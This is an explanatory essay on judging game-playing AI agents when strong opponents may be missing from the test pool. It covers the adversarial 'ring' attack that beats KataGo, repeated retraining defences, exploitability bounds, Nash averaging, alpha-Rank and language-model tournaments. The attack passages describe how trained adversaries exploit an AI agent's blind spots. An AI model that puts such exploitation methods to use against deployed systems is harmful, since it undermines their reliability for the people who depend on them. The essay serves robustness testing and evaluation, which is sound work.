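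The discovery of the cycle matters because it shows that KataGo is beatable. The cycle does not make a novice's play valuable, since a professional would presumably beat both the novice and the attacker, and do no worse than the novice against KataGo.

A person can learn the attack, so the cycle is also one of strategies rather than people. Another of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

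### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with the attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks. It won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

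In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more such positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

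| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from a separate start | 512 | 81% |
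| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining on known attacks stopped those attacks but not new ones. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo usually beat the original attacker and the eight later ones it had trained against, but it still often lost to the ninth. A human player sees only subtle differences between the attacks and can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately. In the attack without a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

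The defences increased the computation needed for a successful attack. The attacker with a separate start won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits after 1,401 days of computation on a standard graphics processor, whereas the original attack had won 94 per cent at that setting after about 1,206 days, against KataGo with only the passing patch. But the defence was hard to extend, since the attackers in the nine-round experiment used 18 times as much computation as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program fully, but that this would require ways of finding attacks with less computation. They also propose replacing self-play with a method such as PSRO, which might discover such attacks and remove the weakness during training.

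Later reports add little direct evidence about the repairs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the exploits of KataGo among the known flaws of programs trained in this way. In August 2026, the Chinese professional Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing in a confused way, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his opinion, not a test.

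A match in July 2026 shows how different the attack is from playing well. The Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts this advantage at about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours a game. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two. Shin thus needed a head start to win with ordinary play, whereas the expert using the ring attack had given a KataGo bot a head start more than four times as large.

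### What a successful search proves

A successful search proves that the agent has a weakness and gives a lower bound on its size. If the attacker plays each colour equally often, a win rate of 97.3 per cent means an exploitability of at least about 0.47 on the scale used here, where the maximum is 0.5. Allowing for chance over 1,000 games lowers this bound to about 0.43, with 95 per cent confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. The tester should measure the win rate in fresh games, not in the ones used to select the attacker.

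A search may find a weakness that no ordinary opponent would find. The ring attack took about a million training games and constant access to KataGo's network. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a developer whose opponents have little access to the agent might reasonably care more about its ordinary results. But using an attack can require much less access than finding it. The human expert needed only the game records to learn the ring attack. Without retraining, the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

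### How to read a failed search

A failed search shows only that a particular method, with a particular budget, found nothing. In the nine-round experiment, the ninth attacker won 42 per cent of its games against the final program at 65,536 visits. Two other attackers, with separate starts, had stopped improving and did badly once the program searched deeply. One of them won only 4 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. Those two attackers' results alone could have suggested, wrongly, that deep search made the program safe.

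The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers in that series also did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The ninth attacker beat all of those versions, so the earlier failures did not show that they were more robust than the others. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three attackers had got stuck during training.

How much a failure should change one's mind depends on how often the search succeeds when a weakness exists. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a program has a serious weakness, and that the search would find it two times in three, roughly the record of the nine attackers. After one failure, the probability of a weakness is

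(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1) = 0.75

Five independent failures would reduce it below 4 per cent. But five runs of the same method aren't independent, because they may all get stuck for the same reason.

A tester can estimate a search's success rate by running it on an agent with a known weakness. Against a poker player who always calls, a best response wins about 50 big blinds a hand. The search method local best response wins nothing if it may only fold or call, and about 49 if it may also bet from the third betting round onward. A tester who tried this first would know to trust the version that can bet. But a search that finds simple weaknesses may still miss subtle ones.

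Recent studies vary in how thoroughly they search for such an opponent. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new opponent for 10,000 updates whenever a game is too large for an exact calculation. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), trained opponents won less and less against a Liar's Poker program as the program gained experience. The paper rightly calls this result a lower bound, because the program may have become safer or merely harder for that kind of learner to exploit. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three kinds of opponent and reports the highest of their scores, which are within about 6 per cent of one another and change by less than 1 per cent with further training. These figures are reassuring but not conclusive, because the attackers on KataGo that got stuck had also stopped improving.

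*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studies attackers that disturb what a single agent observes, and finds that the attacker settings that work best against one defence are seldom the best against another. The study therefore tries 2,328 attackers on each agent, whereas earlier work had used 30, 50 or 216. A new defence tested only against attackers tuned to beat older ones will probably look better than it is.

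A search is easier to interpret when it finds a winning opponent for every agent tested. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against agents from every method tested. Agents from league training lost about 94 per cent of their games, so none of the methods had come close to an equilibrium.

A tester can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly. This search can reveal mistakes quickly, but the tester still has to show that an opponent can bring those situations about.

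### Using the pool as a set of attackers

Training new attackers for every agent takes a lot of computation. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a fixed pool of programs can replace them. The pool has 43 programs, the same number that Hennes and colleagues later used as test opponents, and each game lasts 1,000 throws. An agent's return is its wins minus losses, averaged over the pool. Its exploitability within the pool is its largest average loss to any one program. The aggregate score is the return minus this exploitability.

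| Agent | Average return | Largest loss within the pool | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine, winner of the first competition | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL, trained against the pool | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Language model (Chinchilla) | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Random throws | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

Neither measure would be enough alone. Random throws are safe, but they win nothing from weak opponents. An agent that tries to predict its opponent can win a lot, but its own throws may become predictable.

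The researchers also trained eight opponents against each of the 43 programs. The best trained opponent won 420 points on average, while the best opponent in the pool won 316, or 75 per cent as much. The difference of 104 points is a lower bound on the average discovery gap, the part of exploitability that testing within the pool misses. For most programs, the best pool opponent won between half and all of what the best trained opponent won. The researchers considered this consistent enough to use the pool measure from then on, since it takes less computation, but training opponents was also an imperfect search.

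Small reported losses can also be too high. The true exploitability of random throws is zero, but the table shows a loss of 9 because it reports the largest of 43 noisy averages. An average over 50 games has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the largest of 43 such errors is typically about 8. The best agent trained only against copies of itself had a return of −0.52 and a largest loss of 8.62, which is hardly different from throwing at random. The paper gives this agent an aggregate score of +8.10, apparently by adding the two numbers, but the score is −9.14 by the paper's own definition.

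PopRL's small loss is limited evidence that it would do well against new opponents, because Lanctot and colleagues trained it against copies of itself and the same 43 programs they tested it on. KataGo also beat the attackers it had trained against, but then lost to a new one.

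## Do ranking methods and current tournaments allow for missing opponents?

Searching for new opponents takes a lot of computation, so organisers usually rank only the agents they have. Elo ratings can mislead when results form a cycle, and researchers have proposed methods that handle cycles better, including Nash averaging and α-Rank. But both calculate the ranking from the payoff matrix alone, so neither can allow for an opponent that isn't in it.

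### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018, in the paper that analysed the cycle among the three Go programs. It has three steps:

1. Convert each win probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and put these in a matrix.
2. Find the equilibrium mixture of the pool. If there are several, choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly, as in Nash clustering.
3. Score each agent by its average result against this mixture.

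No agent can score above zero, because nothing in the pool beats the equilibrium. Every agent with a positive weight in the equilibrium scores zero, so these agents tie for first place.

The table applies the method to the invented agents A, B, D and E. It uses win probabilities minus one half instead of log-odds, which changes the equilibrium weights by less than two percentage points.

| Agent | Nash average without E | Nash average with E |
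|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.0375 |
| D | −0.2 | 0 |
| E | not in the pool | 0 |

Without E, the equilibrium is to play A every time, so an agent's score is its result against A. B and D get the same score, although B beats D. With E added, D ties for first and B comes last. Each ranking is correct for its own pool, but a reader couldn't tell from the first that D might rise.

Nash averaging does solve the problem of duplicates. If the pool contains two copies of E, A's plain average drops from first place to last and D's rises to first. The Nash averages stay the same, because the copies share E's weight.

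For this reason, Balduzzi and colleagues recommend including as many agents as possible, and say that weak agents will not bias the results. But a very strong agent can make the results useless. If the organiser adds a program that beats A, B, D and E every time, the equilibrium is to play that program, and the other four all score −0.5. The researchers acknowledge that the method is "only as good as the data" and works best with a diverse set of agents.

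They also point out that the equilibrium can change suddenly. If E beat A by a tiny margin instead of 0.3, D would still tie for first. But if A beat E by that tiny margin, A would beat everyone, and D's score would drop to −0.2. A handful of matches between A and E could therefore decide where D finishes, although D played in none of them.

The same paper extends Elo ratings to handle cycles by giving each agent two extra numbers. When fitted to results from eight Go programs, the extended ratings gave the right favourite in all three pairings of the value network, the policy network and Zen, while ordinary Elo ratings gave the wrong one in two of them. But the extra numbers for a program have to come from its own matches, so these ratings can't predict how a new program would do either.

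### α-Rank

α-Rank, which dates from 2019, borrows its approach from evolutionary biology. It imagines a population whose members all use the same agent. From time to time one member tries another agent from the pool, and the new agent either spreads to everyone or dies out. An agent's score is the share of time, in the long run, that the population spends using it.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give the formula for the chance that a new agent takes over:

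(1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−αmΔ))

Here Δ is the new agent's score minus the old one's, m is the size of the population, and α controls how strongly success is rewarded. If α is very large, a better agent always takes over, a worse one never does, and an equally good one takes over with probability 1/m.

In the pool of A, B and D, the population settles on A permanently, so A scores 100 per cent and the others zero. With E added, the population never settles, because E replaces A, D replaces E, either A or B replaces D, and A replaces B. If the population is large enough that ties don't matter, it spends a third of its time on A, a third on E, and a sixth each on B and D.

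α-Rank therefore ranks B equal to D, whereas Nash averaging ranks B last. α-Rank only compares one agent with another, so it doesn't account for the even mixture of A and D that dominates B. Its main advantage is that it also works for games that have many players or aren't zero-sum, where equilibria can be too hard to compute.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) still uses α-Rank. It compares search algorithms written by a language model with 15 established ones in more than 400 environments, including some games that the system had not seen while developing the algorithms. These games show whether an algorithm works in new games, but it was still compared with the same 15 established algorithms. The researchers warn that testing against unchanging opponents can reward an algorithm for exploiting those opponents'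 flaws, so during development they regularly replaced the opponent with the best agent found so far.

### Unplayed matches and unbuilt agents

Rowland and colleagues studied how to rank agents when the results are noisy or some pairs have played too few matches. Their first guarantee for very large α assumes that any two agents' expected scores against the same opponent differ by at least g. If payoffs lie between −M and M, α-Rank gives the exact ranking with a probability of at least 1 − δ when every combination of agents plays more than

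8M² ln(2SK/δ) / g²

matches, where K is the number of players and S is the number of combinations. Ten agents in a two-player game form 100 combinations, counting which player uses which agent. With M = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and g = 0.05, each combination needs about 7,200 matches. With g = 0.01, each needs about 180,000. The guarantee doesn't cover the pool of A, B, D and E at all, because B and D do equally well against A.

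Nobody knows g in advance, so the researchers also developed a method that chooses which matches to play as results come in. It keeps a margin of error for each estimate and stops comparing two scores once their margins no longer overlap. They proved it correct with high probability, provided there are no exact ties. It can still take many matches. In a simulated soccer tournament with ten agents, the method had to settle 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions used all 100,000 matches allowed.

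Their third result is a way to calculate an agent's highest and lowest possible α-Rank scores from upper and lower limits on each payoff. It can be used even when a match has not been played. Suppose A, B, D and E all exist but A and E have never met, so their result must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. D's score is zero if A wins and a sixth if E wins. The calculation therefore gives D a range from zero to a sixth, and the organiser can find out which end is right by having A and E play.

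Now suppose that nobody has built E. With accurate results for A, B and D, the same calculation gives D a range from zero to zero. The ranking looks certain, although adding E would change it. The organiser can't put limits on E's results, because the table has no row for E, and can't arrange a match against it.

Rowland and colleagues also tried estimating missing results from patterns in the known ones. This too requires both agents to have played at least one match. All their guarantees assume a fixed list of strategies, so they help when some matches between listed agents haven't been played, but not when an agent hasn't been built.

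### Language models in Game Arena

*Game Arena* is a large, carefully run tournament on the competition website Kaggle. The 2026 report covers chess, heads-up poker and Werewolf. The researchers say they selected the top ten models from five companies as of February 2026, but the leaderboards differ slightly in size.

| Game | Models on the leaderboard | Amount of play | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
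| Chess | 11 | 40 games per pair | Elo rating |
| Poker | 10 | 20,000 hands per pair | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
| Werewolf | 8 | 31,472 games in total | Rating based on an equilibrium over models and roles |

The organisers took care to reduce the effects of luck. In chess, each model plays 20 games with each colour against each opponent. In poker, the models play every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Werewolf has eight players per game, and the rating separates a model's skill from the luck of getting a favourable role.

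Werewolf is the only game for which the report includes a search for cycles. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often each did better than the other in the same game. The results form a complete order from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5 mini, with no cycles.

They then repeated the count on random samples of the games. Samples as large as the original contained 0.05 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained about two. Small tournaments can therefore show cycles that disappear with more games. This makes it more likely that chance produced many of the cycles in the 2025 study of 20 language models. The Werewolf count also adds up results across all roles and teammates. If one model were good at deceiving another only when playing a werewolf, the total might not show it.

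The chess ratings can't rule out cycles, because fitting a single rating to each model always produces an order. A cycle would probably be easiest to miss among the three models with the closest ratings, Claude Opus 4.5 (236), Sonnet 4.5 (189) and Haiku 4.5 (122). If the ratings were accurate, Opus would score about 66 per cent against Haiku. With 40 games and no draws, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so Game Arena would not reliably detect a weak cycle among models of similar strength.

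The poker results probably contain a cycle. GPT-5.2 won more than half its matches against each of the other nine models, and o3 lost only to GPT-5.2, so neither can be part of one. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, but it won 55 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. It lost to the other seven models. If either Gemini model beat Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 or one of the two Claude models, then the Gemini model, the model it beat and GPT-5 mini form a cycle.

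If neither did, Gemini 3 Flash can have won only one of its nine pairings, the one against Gemini 3 Pro. Yet it made a profit overall, which would be possible if it won heavily in that pairing and lost narrowly in the rest. Grok 4 had the third-highest winnings although it came out ahead in only three pairings. If each 100-hand episode counts as a match, a pair plays 200 matches and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The 55 per cent could therefore also be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 65 per cent.

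GPT-5 mini also affects everyone else's score. It lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands, so the other nine models won an average of 10.5. If the organisers had left GPT-5 mini out, that average would have been zero, and Gemini 3 Flash, which won 5.5, might not have made a profit.

These results show how a particular group of models did against one another. Newer models have since overtaken them, and the tournament doesn't show how even the old ones would do against an opponent built to beat them. Stockfish, the chess engine the researchers used to analyse the games, would presumably have beaten them all.

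The poker format tests whether models can find weaknesses on their own. Each player sees the other's cards after every hand, and the instructions tell them to exploit any weaknesses they notice. But their record of past hands resets after 100 hands, so a model has at most 99 hands to learn from, whereas the attacker that beat KataGo trained on about a million games.

A model's rank depends on the game as well as the opponents. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth in poker, where GPT-5.2 came first.

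### Two studies that changed the opponents

In *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (2026), Deng, Xu and colleagues had 54 programs play rock-paper-scissors in matches of 500 throws. The programs were three versions each of 18 methods, which ranged from random throws to neural networks that learn during play. The researchers also ran a smaller tournament with 19 programs using the same 18 methods.

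The two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. About a quarter of the pairs of methods changed order. The best method in the large tournament, a recurrent neural network that predicts the opponent's next throw, scored 933 points in the small one, where the best method, a reinforcement learning program, scored 3,985.

The study shows that rankings can change with the pool, but it is less clear why. The small pool included every method in the same proportions as the large pool, except for a second copy of the recurrent network. The change must therefore come from something else, such as differences between versions of a method or the number of opponents the learning programs could practise on. In a third tournament, the researchers removed two kinds of program that were easy to exploit. The recurrent network came first again, so its success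 in the large pool didn't depend entirely on those easy wins.

Deng and colleagues also counted 177 cycles of three among the 18 methods in the smaller tournament. Of the 816 possible trios, about 204 would be expected to form cycles if chance had decided every result. The researchers counted any positive average as a win. The strongest cycles look genuine. In the clearest one, each method beat the next by at least 37 points on average, whereas the average of ten matches between two random players would have a standard error of about 6. Most of the 177 have a much weaker link, so the total is weak evidence of how many are real.

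α-Rank gave the highest score in this pool to the player who throws at random. The researchers call this counterintuitive, and suggest that a strategy which avoids heavy losses survives well when there are many cycles. Random throws are safe even against opponents that nobody has built, but they came seventh by total points because they can't exploit anyone. Which ranking is better depends on whether the user cares more about safety or about beating weak opponents.

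*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies against new opponents more directly. It compared three systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a strategy's code and keeps the versions that do well. The game was capture the flag between two teams of three boats. During development, each system tested its strategies against five known opponents. The final strategies then played these five and five others that the systems had not used. The table shows the percentage of games won, averaged over three runs.

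| System | Language model | Known opponents | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 34.2 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8 | 31.2 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3 | 33.5 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2 | 26.2 |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did best against the known opponents, but FAMOU won nearly twice as many games against the held-out ones. Anyone who looked only at the known opponents would have chosen the wrong system. All six combinations did worse against the held-out opponents. Some of the drop may be because these opponents were stronger, but that wouldn't explain why ShinkaEvolve's results fell so much further than FAMOU's.

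FAMOU, the researchers' own system, adds its best strategies to the pool of opponents as it runs. It also gives more weight to the opponent it finds hardest, and tests promising strategies over 20 games per opponent instead of three. The extra games matter because the three-game scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the longer tests. When the researchers removed one feature at a time, removing the longer tests lowered the score most. Keeping the pool of opponents fixed also lowered the score, but they ran each of these variants only once, so the difference could be chance. FAMOU also used more computation than its rivals.

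The held-out opponents were handwritten strategies, like most of the known ones, and nobody had designed them to beat the strategies being tested. Testing against them measures how well a strategy copes with unfamiliar opponents of a similar kind, which is easier than facing a trained attacker. FAMOU's results in a 2026 competition are better evidence. Its strategy came first in the part played with real hardware and third in the simulated part.

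### Cycles that come from the judge

The rules determine who wins in chess or poker, but when a person or a language model judges which of two answers is better, a cycle may come from the judge. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back to Blackwell* that the judge may be inconsistent on a single criterion or may combine several criteria into one verdict. Suppose that three answers rank X, Y, Z for accuracy, Y, Z, X for clarity and Z, X, Y for brevity. A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even though each criterion gives a consistent order. They found that asking a language model to judge each criterion separately reduced cycles but did not eliminate them. A cycle of this kind doesn't show that one model has learned to counter another, and a different judge might not produce it. An organiser can check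 whether the judge caused a cycle by repeating the comparisons with the same judge and then with others.

### What a tournament report should state

A report should first explain how the organisers chose the pool, which agents they considered but left out, whether several agents are versions of the same program, and whether anyone changed the pool after seeing results. *Game Arena* gives the date of its selection and says that it limited the number of models so that each pair could play enough matches. This tells readers not to expect weaker models or specialised game-playing programs in the results.

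Results against held-out opponents should appear separately, as in the capture-the-flag study. The organisers should choose these opponents before the test and make sure no developer has used them for training or for selecting a final version. Saying who built them also helps, since opponents from another team are more likely to play differently.

The report should also show how the ranking changes when agents join or leave. Removing agents requires no new matches if the agents don't learn from one match to the next. For the pool of A, B, D and E, one can recalculate the Nash averages with each agent left out in turn. A falls from joint first to last without D, and D falls from joint first to joint last without E. Leaving out B changes nothing for the others. A's position therefore depends on D, and D's on E, which the full ranking doesn't show. In Game Arena's poker tournament, the obvious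 agent to leave out is GPT-5 mini.

If the organisers trained opponents to exploit the agents, they should report the best result against each agent and how much effort went into finding it, including the number of training games, the amount of computation, the number of separate attempts, and whether the attacker could see inside the agent or only play against it. Readers need these details to judge how much a failed search shows. For example, a failed search for weaknesses in KataGo with a hundredth of the successful attack's budget would have been weak evidence that the program was safe.
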